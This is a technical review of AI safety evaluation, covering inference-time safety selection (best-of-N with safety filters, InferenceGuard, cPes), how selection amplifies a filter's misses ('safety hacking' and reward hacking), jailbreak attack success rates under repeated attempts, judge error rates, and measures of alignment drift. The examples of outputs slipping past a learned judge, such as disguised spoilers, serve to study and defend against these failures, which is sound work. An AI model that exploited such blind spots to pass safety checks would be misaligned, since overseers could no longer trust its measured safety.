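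Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can fine-tune a copy for harmful purposes and measure what it can do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such a test before release. OpenAI found that the fine-tuned versions did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The test measures how much harm a model could do without its safety training, but doesn't show that the safety training would withstand fine-tuning.

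*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can also weaken closed models if the company lets customers train their own versions. But the company can inspect the customers' training data, limit how much fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of a response, as Qi and colleagues propose, and filter the output.

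## What happens when outputs are selected against an imperfect safety check

If a model still produces some unsafe responses after training, a developer can sample several responses to a prompt and return only an acceptable one. In constrained best-of-N, the model writes N responses, a safety model discards those it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model scores the rest. The system returns the highest-scoring response, or declines to answer if all N were discarded.

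Extra samples should help because they give the system more responses to choose from. If a model answers a prompt safely half the time, ten independent samples will include at least one safe response 99.9% of the time. The safety and reward models then have to pick out a safe one. Supporters of selection can cite two related methods with mathematical guarantees.

### Putting a price on harm

Chittepu and colleagues published Lagrangian reward augmentation in July 2026. It applies Safe RLHF's objective while the model is in use, without changing its weights. That objective is to maximize the learned reward r minus a KL penalty of strength β, while keeping the average learned cost c at or below a limit τ.

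The method keeps every response as a candidate and gives it the score r − λc, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier as in Safe RLHF. Best-of-N then returns the response with the highest score.

To choose λ, the developer minimises a function of that one number:

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}\Big]+\lambda\tau$$

The slope of g at a given λ equals the limit τ minus the average cost of the optimal model for that λ, so g is lowest where the average cost equals τ, or at λ = 0 if the cost there is already below τ. Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To be cautious, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and chose a λ near the top of the resulting range. The resampling took about two minutes.

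They also prove that the estimated λ is probably close to the ideal one, given enough prompts and responses. The bound is very loose. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers values of λ from 0 to 1, the theorem applies only with more than nine million responses per prompt. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the calibration works. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B with N = 20, where a lower cost means a safer response.

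| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The average cost stayed under the limit wherever a solution existed. The last two rows show that selection can't yield a response safer than the safest one the model writes.

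When learned models scored the responses, the method was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, though Safe RLHF did better than both. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-N, however, were almost the same whether λ was zero, the calibrated value or much higher. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini's ratings conflate helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. Another possibility is that selection lowered the learned cost without making the responses much safer.

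### A safety budget for each response

A limit on the average cost lets very safe responses make up for harmful ones. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, set a limit for each response instead. Their system, InferenceGuard, starts every response with a safety budget d and subtracts the cost of each token. Leaving out a discount factor close to 1, the remaining budget z is

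$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c(y_t),\qquad z_0=d$$

A response that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty. Ji and colleagues prove that if the optimal policy has a finite average penalty, it stays within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. Any chance of an over-budget response would make the average infinite.

The working system only approximates the optimal policy. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and repeats. A small network trained on the model's activations predicts which partial responses will finish within the budget. If every continuation fails, the system tries again with different tokens, but if the last attempt also fails, it continues from the failed continuations.

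InferenceGuard raised the share of responses within the budget from 29% to 91% for Alpaca-7B, and from 76% to 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. Best-of-N with a similar budget reached 66% on Alpaca-7B with 500 samples. The theorem's guarantee does not hold for the practical system, since 9% of Alpaca-7B's responses still exceeded the budget. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, but many of the average costs in the results are below zero.

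Both guarantees concern a learned cost model. In their experiments, Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to classify each response as safe or unsafe. Suppose the library chatbot's cost model assigns a high cost to the sentence "The murderer is the gardener" but a low cost to "The gardener writes to her from prison". The second sentence reveals just as much, but it would use little of the budget and add little to the average cost. Ji and colleagues also leave jailbreaks to future work.

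### How selection finds the filter's mistakes

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction. The winning bidder has often overestimated the item's value, and the highest-scoring response has often been scored too high. More samples bring higher scores, but also larger overestimates. Under certain assumptions, Khalaf and colleagues prove that the true quality of the chosen response changes direction at most once as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as N grew.

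A safety filter may not prevent the worst of this, even though it limits the reward model to choosing from accepted responses. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, August 2026) shows why. Some accepted responses are unsafe ones that the filter missed. If the reward model tends to give these high scores, they can be a small share of accepted responses but a large share of those returned. Wachi and colleagues use the term "safety hacking" for returning an unsafe response that passes the learned check, which can happen without an attacker.

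Let Ψ<sub>A</sub>(t) be the probability that a single sample belongs to group A and scores above t, and define Ψ<sub>B</sub>(t) in the same way for group B. For any scores t and s, the probability of safety hacking is at least

$$\big(1-\Psi_A(t)\big)^N-\big(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\big)^N$$

and at most

$$1-\big(1-\Psi_B(s)\big)^N+\big(1-\Psi_A(s)-\Psi_B(s)\big)^N$$

The lower bound is the probability that at least one unsafe accepted response scores above t and no safe one does, which guarantees that an unsafe response is selected. The upper bound comes from the reverse case, in which at least one safe response scores above s and no unsafe one does, so a safe response is selected.

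In Wachi and colleagues' example, 1% of samples are unsafe but accepted, and score above every safe response. If t is the highest safe score, Ψ<sub>A</sub> is 0 and Ψ<sub>B</sub> is 0.01, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99<sup>N</sup>. The bound is 1% for one sample, 18% for 20, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

The upper bound can be reassuringly low. If 10% of samples are safe and score above s, but only 0.01% are unsafe, pass the safety check and score above s, the probability of safety hacking with 100 samples is at most about 1%.

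Failure becomes certain in the limit if some sequence of scores t<sub>N</sub> satisfies

$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N)\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad N\,\Psi_B(t_N)\to\infty$$

These products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe accepted responses that score above t<sub>N</sub>. As N grows, the safe number must fall toward zero while the unsafe number keeps growing. The 1% example meets this condition with t<sub>N</sub> fixed at the highest safe score. Wachi and colleagues show that the condition also holds if the reward model's errors are roughly normally distributed, with a wider spread for unsafe responses, and true quality varies within a limited range. With enough samples, the wider spread eventually gives an unsafe response the highest score, however rare unsafe responses are.

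They checked this with a simulation in which 39% of responses were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. Reward errors were five times as spread out for unsafe responses as for safe ones. The unsafe share of returned responses rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. When the spread was the same for both groups, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32.

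### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose a model gives a safe response 99.9% of the time and an unsafe one 0.1% of the time. The filter accepts both, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. The filter classifies 99.9% of samples correctly, but best-of-N returns the unsafe response whenever it appears among the N samples. The chance of that is 2% with 20 samples and 95% with 3,000. Making the filter's mistakes ten times rarer only raises the number of samples needed to reach the same failure rate by a factor of ten.

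Even a reward model with a tiny average error can select an unsafe response, because that response needs only a slightly higher score than the others to win. Average accuracy describes a typical sample rather than the extreme one that best-of-N returns. A filter that misses more unsafe responses can therefore be safer in this system if the reward model gives those responses low scores.

### Limiting concentration

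If the system picked at random from the accepted responses, the unsafe share would be the same for every N. Call this share κ. Wachi and colleagues' remedy is to limit how far selection can depart from such a random choice. For a selection rule π and the distribution of accepted responses π<sub>acc</sub>, they measure concentration by

$$C=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{acc}}(y)}$$

C is 1 for a random choice and increases as the rule favours fewer responses. They prove that

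$$\big|P_\pi(\text{unsafe})-\kappa\big|\le\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

If κ is 1% and C is at most 2, the unsafe share can't exceed about 11%, however many responses the model writes. Under best-of-N, C grows with N. With 100 accepted responses and no tied scores, C is about 50, and the limit on the unsafe share rises to 71%.

Constrained pessimistic sampling (cPes) builds in a limit on C. It adapts an algorithm by Huang and colleagues whose performance provably does not get worse as N grows. After limiting extreme scores to a fixed range, cPes gives each accepted response the weight

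$$w(y)=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{r(y)-u}{\beta}\Big)$$

The software sets u so that the weights average 1, then draws a response with probability proportional to its weight. C is then at most 1 + (range of scores)/β.

Suppose the library chatbot has three accepted replies, with scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the filter missed a spoiler in the highest-scoring one. The table shows the chance of returning each reply.

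| Selection rule | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 (spoiler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| cPes, β = 2 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| cPes, β = 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Best-of-N | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No setting of β brings the spoiler below a third, because cPes can't identify which accepted reply is unsafe. Reducing κ requires a better filter. A large β also loses much of the benefit of choosing good answers. In the simulation, cPes with β = 1 kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N, but with β = 0.02 that share reached 15% at N = 8,192.

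### Tests on a language model

Wachi and colleagues also tested selection on 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses to each prompt. A response passed the safety check if Llama Guard 3 gave it at least a 95% probability of being safe, and the Beaver reward model ranked the responses that passed. The judge was a classifier from HarmBench, one of the three collections. They tested values of N, the number of responses available for selection, by doubling from 1 to 256.

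Best-of-N can return an unsafe response because the filter accepted no safe one (exposure) or because an unsafe response outscored every safe one (ranking). The table shows how often each happened, as a share of the prompts that received an answer. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Filter and reward model | N | Unsafe responses | From exposure | From ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
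| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Drawing more samples nearly solved the exposure problem, but with Beaver the ranking problem grew by more than the exposure problem shrank. As N increased, Beaver's scores for the chosen responses rose, while GPT-5 mini's ratings of them, which took safety into account, fell.

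The Skywork row is the best evidence that ranking was responsible. The responses, the filter's decisions and the judge's labels were the same as in the first two rows, and only the reward model changed, but the unsafe share fell as N grew. Beaver comes from the Safe RLHF project, which trained its reward model on helpfulness alone, so it probably favours responses that comply with harmful requests. With Skywork, cPes did worse than best-of-N (8.7% unsafe), because it made less use of a ranking that favoured safe responses.

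The increases with Beaver are modest for 256 times as many samples, and far short of the near-certain failure in the theory. The ShieldGemma result is weaker evidence because its two rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. But that system also declined to answer 14% of the prompts with one sample and only 1% with 256. As a share of all prompts, unsafe answers rose from roughly 10% to 15%. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the apparent safety hacking may be disagreement between two imperfect classifiers.

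Robots can fail in the same way. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm use a deliberately flawed checker to choose among N possible movements (*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*). In one test, the system considered only movements that the checker predicted to be safe, but the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement still rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

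Across all 60 of Khattar and colleagues' tasks combined, however, increasing the number of candidate movements from 1 to 75 slightly reduced safety violations even with the faulty checkers, from 10.3% of attempts to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for a perfect checker. The serious increases in violations occurred in particular tasks. Sampling from several high-scoring movements instead of always taking the top one reduced violations further, but no single setting was best for every kind of error.

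### When the result does not apply

A system that samples one response per request has nothing to rank, so its unsafe share stays at κ. Anthropic's classifiers check a response as the model writes it, so best-of-N safety hacking does not affect their red-teaming counts. An attacker can still resend a request until the filter makes a mistake.

Drawing more samples also doesn't make the output less safe if the filter accepts nothing unsafe, or if the reward model reliably scores safe responses higher. The Skywork result shows only that ranking by its scores helped up to N = 256. At a larger N, a few unsafe responses with very high scores could still be selected most often.

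Wachi and colleagues' proofs require independent samples and a single round of filtering, so they do not cover value-filtered decoding or InferenceGuard, which check the text repeatedly as the model writes. Wachi and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that step-by-step search could amplify a filter's mistakes more because it keeps steering towards high scores.

A developer who uses best-of-N can check for this problem before choosing N by sampling many responses and getting safety labels from a judge other than the filter. If most of the highest-scoring responses that the filter accepts are unsafe, sampling more will probably make the system less safe.

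## How unsafe output is counted

A separate judge labels the responses, and most papers summarize these labels as an attack success rate, the percentage of adversarial attempts that produced a response labelled unsafe. This rate depends on the prompts, the number of attempts at each one, the decoding settings (temperature and the other sampling rules), the judge, the score threshold for labelling a response unsafe, and the averaging method.

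Suppose a researcher asks the library chatbot for the endings of 100 novels, and each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a spoiler. Each row of the table changes one choice. The numbers are invented.

| Choice | Change | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | One attempt per prompt and a perfect judge | 5% |
| Prompts | 20 prompts ask only for the author's name, and the test counts any answer as a success | 24% |
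| Attempts | Ten attempts per prompt, and one spoiler is enough | 40% |
| Decoding settings | A lower temperature halves the chance of a spoiler | 2.5% |
| Judge | The judge misses half the spoilers | 2.5% |
| Threshold | Hints count too, and another 10% of responses contain one | 15% |
| Averaging | All the spoilers come from 10 prompts about new novels, which fail half the time, and new and old novels get equal weight | 25% |

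Real tests have included harmless prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier comparison had counted its models as failing on 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts before any jailbreak was applied.

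The wording of the prompts also affects the count. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Chinese prompts to four large models. Between 0.9% and 3.4% of the responses to plainly worded prompts were unsafe, compared with 12% to 30% when the prompts disguised their purpose. The two sets contain different mixtures of prompts, so the disguise may not explain the whole gap.

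### One attempt or many

Despite its name, an attack success rate usually counts prompts, and a prompt counts as a success if any attempt at it works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a chatbot has the same probability p = 0.05 of giving an unsafe response to every prompt, the chance of at least one unsafe response in N = 10 independent attempts at a prompt is 40%. The average p isn't enough to predict this result. A second chatbot that fails half the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest also averages 5%, but its chance of at least one failure in ten attempts, averaged over all prompts, is only about 10%.

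Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict what a persistent attacker could achieve. They try every prompt n times and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities of the prompts. One of its parameters, α, describes how many prompts have a probability near zero. If A<sub>n</sub> is the success rate with n attempts, then for large N

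$$1-A_N\approx(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 74% of prompts have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Ten times as many attempts would cut the remaining 26% to about 10%, for a success rate of 90%. With a smaller α, the success rate would rise more slowly. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the rate at 1,000. Their average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The formula applies to an attacker who repeats the same kind of attempt, not to one who learns from failures.

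Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. When Feng and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

Some published comparisons give one attack more attempts per prompt than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack had 392 attempts at each prompt, and the established one had a single attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the prompts from the earlier jailbreak comparison to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in that comparison had scored 88%, though with a different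 judge.

Decoding settings matter partly because they change how much repeated attempts differ. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose because many prompts that had almost never worked began to work occasionally.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured the same instability without jailbreaks. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Some of these changes arose because the judge labelled similar text differently. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the overall verdict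 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

### What the main test sets count

The oldest kind of test measures the toxicity of continuations. RealToxicityPrompts (2020) gives a model the opening of a naturally occurring text, and a classifier scores how offensive the continuation is. Dangerous instructions would get a low score if they were polite, even if they were accurate. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers have since moved from such classifiers to using language models as judges.

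Tests of harmful requests count how often a model complies when it should have declined. Researchers were still using AdvBench (2023) and HarmBench (2024) in 2026. HarmBench has 400 requests, and its judge decides whether each response carries out the request. A quarter of the requests concern copyright, so a model's overall score can depend heavily on how often it reproduces song lyrics.

StrongREJECT, also from 2024, is designed to exclude answers that comply but would help nobody. It scores a refusal 0 and any other response from 0 to 1, based on how specific and convincing it is. Researchers now also use its judge on other test sets. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, uses it with a threshold of 0.5 to select responses to HarmBench prompts.

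Rubric grading compares the answer with what an unprotected model would give. In the method that Sharma and colleagues developed at Anthropic, language models write a list of criteria for each question, and several grading calls count how many the response meets. A response counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many as the unprotected model's answer. The threshold is 8 if the unprotected model meets 16 criteria, but 5 if a weaker model meets 10. Two companies using the same rubric can therefore have different thresholds. Anthropic uses this grading to count vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries. That count can't be converted into an attack success rate, because the queries include every failed experiment.

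Newer test sets often follow a particular policy. Yang and colleagues started from 269 specific risks in an internal policy and labelled each response safe, unsafe or disputed. Under that policy, a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking is unsafe if the model adds no warning. One judge they tested rated such a translation safe and another rated it unsafe. A judge can therefore be marked wrong because it follows a different policy.

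### How often judges are wrong

Yang and colleagues tested seven judges on 35,508 responses to the disguised prompts. All seven were guard models, which developers also use as filters. Three strong language models proposed the correct labels, a fourth reviewed their disagreements, and human experts checked samples, focusing on disputed cases. About 20% of the responses with a settled label were unsafe. The last column of the table combines this share with each judge's error rates to give the unsafe rate a researcher using that judge would have reported.

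| Judge | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Accuracy | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 82% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 82% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, middle label counted as safe | 45% | 7% | 84% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, middle label counted as unsafe | 60% | 15% | 80% | 24% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 83% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 34% | 64% |

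Depending on the judge, the same responses would have looked from 7% to 64% unsafe. Accuracy is a poor guide to this problem because most of the responses were safe, so a judge that called everything safe would have been right 80% of the time. WildGuard was right 82% of the time but missed three-quarters of the unsafe responses. YuFeng-XGuard's figure of 23% is close to the true rate partly because its false alarms offset its misses. These were hard cases in one language, and some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since no expert checked most of them. Yang and colleagues did keep the seven judges separate from the four models that produced the labels, and they advise against using the same models to create and validate labels.

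Human labels give a more reliable standard. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. StrongREJECT's judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but the human labellers judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench judge's accuracy on responses to plain requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

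These results don't mean that judges are useless on ordinary output, because the researchers left out every response that StrongREJECT's judge had called safe, including the obvious refusals that are easy to label. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about how many unsafe responses judges miss. Its strongest finding is that false alarms can inflate the reported success of attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, 100 attempts will produce at least one false alarm for 63% of prompts. In one example, an attack that relied on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

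A judge's instructions also affect the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and gave them to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge used each version to rate the same responses from six models to HarmBench's 400 requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed within about 2 percentage points. Most of the variation came from changes in phrasing, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" in one version and a "senior AI safety evaluator" in another.

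The top and bottom of the safety ranking mostly stayed the same, but models in the middle often changed order. Copyright was the most sensitive category, with a swing of 40 points, compared with 4 for chemical and biological harms. The wording of the instructions may therefore matter less for the most dangerous requests than the headline figures suggest.

When Zhang divided the 12 versions among three judge models, the average agreement between versions, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was right.

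### How a missed answer becomes an improvement

An unfamiliar style can make a judge miss more unsafe answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them unsafe, as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person relabelled the new versions and agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The HarmBench judge missed 12% of the unsafe responses in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. WildGuard's misses rose from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard 3's fell slightly. Only 50 responses were unsafe, so the HarmBench judge's increase amounts to 12 more missed responses.

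Suppose a steering method makes a model's answers more literary but no safer. The model gives 200 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts both before and after steering, and the judge never marks a safe answer as unsafe. The judge misses 12% of the unsafe answers before steering and counts 176, but misses 36% afterwards and counts 128. The reported rate falls from 17.6% to 12.8%, an apparent improvement of 27%, although the number of unsafe answers hasn't changed.

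Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If a is the true unsafe rate, t the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, the expected reported rate is

$$R=t\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

In their example, two systems are each unsafe half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet it flags 46% of the first system's responses as unsafe and 60% of the second's. This happens if it flags 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The comparison is unfair despite the equal accuracy, because the judge undercounts unsafe responses from the first system and overcounts them from the second.

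A researcher who knows t and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$a=\frac{R-f}{t-f}$$

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction for scores from language-model judges in general, using error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample.

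The sample has to come from the system under test. A researcher who used the second system's error rates to correct the first system's result would get (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or about 27%. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks researchers to justify using one set of error rates for several models. A test of a safety method needs labels from before and after the method is applied, since it may change the style of the responses as well as their safety. The correction also becomes unstable when t is close to f, because it then divides by a number near zero, and no formula can correct the results of a judge that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often.

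### The same judge for training and testing

The danger is greater when a method learns from the judge that later scores it. The study of value-filtered decoding used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge for both training and scoring. This model was also one of the three base models, so in part of the experiment it assessed text from an identical model. Chouldechova and colleagues note that other researchers have found that language-model judges can favour their own output.

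Suppose the library chatbot gives away the ending in 10% of its replies: 9% state it outright and 1% hide it in a rhetorical question. The judge detects only outright statements, so its measured rate is 9%. A value estimator trained on the judge's labels learns to score rhetorical questions as safe. Steering then removes all the outright spoilers, but a third of them return as rhetorical questions. The true rate is now 4%, while the measured rate is zero. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training on the judge's labels rewards any spoiler the judge misses.

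A second judge that recognised rhetorical questions would report 4%. Even if it were less accurate overall, it could still be useful if its mistakes differed from those the method had learned to exploit. An improvement would be more likely to be real if both judges reported a similar one. If the first judge reported a much larger improvement, the researcher could read the responses on which the two disagreed.

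The judge agreed with Einbinder and colleagues 91% of the time, which suggests that it is generally competent. High agreement was to be expected, because they had revised its instructions to bring it closer to human labels. To find out whether the judge misses more unsafe output after steering, they would need separate error rates for the base model's responses and the steered ones.

Judges built on different models can still make the same mistakes, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. On responses that all the other judges had mislabelled, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. Averaging the judges' scores didn't solve the problem. People therefore still need to label some of the responses, including a random sample of those that every judge labelled safe.

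### Fixed tests, adaptive tests and fair comparisons

Results on a fixed test set overstate how well a defence protects against attackers who adapt. The developer can improve the defence until it handles the known prompts, but attackers keep looking for prompts that it doesn't handle.

Human red-teaming is an adaptive test because participants see what fails and change their approach. It can also measure the effort needed to defeat a safeguard. In Anthropic's tests, attackers found four jailbreaks that got a model protected by the older pair of classifiers to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. These took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own estimates. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. This suggests that the newer system took more work to defeat, but a single success gives little idea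 of how long the next would take. The result also depends on the attackers' skill and the rewards offered, so a fixed test is still better for checking whether an update has broken something that used to work.

Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing, with the same rule for attempts and the same definition of success, and each measures it accurately. They recommend that researchers define the unsafe behaviour and the attacker's resources before the test, check that answering each prompt would be unsafe, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

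Many published figures can't be ranked against each other because they were measured differently. Wang and colleagues reported a 1% attack success rate for their steering method, counting responses without a stock refusal phrase as successful attacks. Anthropic's 4.4% for its classifiers comes from different prompts, a different model and another way of grading, so the lower number doesn't show that steering is the stronger defence.

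Zhang suggests publishing the judge's exact instructions with the unsafe-output rate, and reporting the range of results across several wordings. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends giving confidence intervals and stating what they cover, since an interval based only on the choice of test prompts leaves out uncertainty about the judge. For example, a reported rate of 10% on 1,000 prompts has a sampling error of about 2 points either way, but in Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge's instructions moved four of the six models' rates by 14 points or more.

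## What a reduction in drift measures

Das, Jain and Chadha report that TraceAlign reduces what they call "alignment drift" by 85%. They define the drift rate as the share of adversarial test prompts that yield an unsafe completion. The reduction is the fall in that rate divided by the rate before the defence. Despite its name, the drift rate involves no comparison with an earlier model. Other researchers use "drift" for different quantities, some of which can rise while unsafe output falls.

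"Drift" can mean a change between model releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared attack success rates for older and newer models from four families. For GPT models, the rate rose by 18% on multimodal prompts and fell by 4% on text-only ones. Claude's overall rate rose by 10% and Pixtral's fell by 7%, but Claude models were the safest of the four families and Pixtral models the least safe. Drift is therefore a poor indicator of how safe a model is.

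### Distance from a reference model

KL divergence from a reference model can be large whether or not the change is an improvement. Suppose the library chatbot reveals the ending in half its replies to a certain question. One change to the model cuts this to 1%, and another raises it to 60%. If each reply counts only as a spoiler or not, the KL divergence from the original is 0.64 after the first change and 0.02 after the second, so the safer version has drifted about 30 times as far.

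Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, use KL divergence to study conversations. They measure context drift, in which a model loses track of the conversation, and distinguish it from alignment drift, in which it departs from its intended values or policies. At each turn t they calculate

$$D_t=\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

where q<sub>t</sub> is the next-token distribution of the model under test and p<sub>t</sub> is that of GPT-4.1, which also receives the user's original goal. In one experiment, three open models played customers of a shop and an airline. The researchers reminded them of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

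| Measure | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from GPT-4.1 (lower is closer) | 5.83 | 5.39 |
| Similarity in meaning (higher is closer) | 0.573 | 0.556 |
| Judge's rating out of 5 | 2.84 | 3.30 |

The reminders moved the model closer to GPT-4.1 by KL divergence but further from it by similarity. Qwen 2 7B showed the same disagreement. Similarity changed by only 1% to 3%, and the judge's ratings suggest that the reminders helped, but a researcher using similarity alone would have reported more drift.

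### Safety lost in later fine-tuning

Drift can also mean the safety that a model loses when a developer fine-tunes it for another task. In *AlignGuard-LoRA*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) measure this loss with DriftCheck, a test they built from 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones. Their team includes all three TraceAlign researchers. They calculate drift as the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts before fine-tuning minus its rate afterwards. LoRA, the fine-tuning method they modify, saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Their version penalises changes in the directions that they expect to affect safety most.

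Before fine-tuning, the model refused 91.3% of harmful prompts. After ordinary LoRA training on summarisation it refused 71.4%, and after AlignGuard training 92.3%. Drift, measured as the fall in refusal rate, was therefore 19.9 percentage points with ordinary LoRA and −1.0 with AlignGuard, a reduction of 105%. But the paper describes this as a 50% reduction, which would have meant a refusal rate of about 81% after AlignGuard training.

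The paper also defines a combined score, where R is the refusal rate on harmful prompts and T is a measure of toxicity:

$$\mathrm{ADS}=|R_{\text{before}}-R_{\text{after}}|+0.5\,|T_{\text{before}}-T_{\text{after}}|$$

The absolute values make an improvement count as drift. If toxicity stays the same, a model whose refusal rate rises from 71% to 91% gets the same score as one whose rate falls from 91% to 71%. In the summarisation example, AlignGuard's one-point improvement would count as drift, so the reduction in drift would be 95%.

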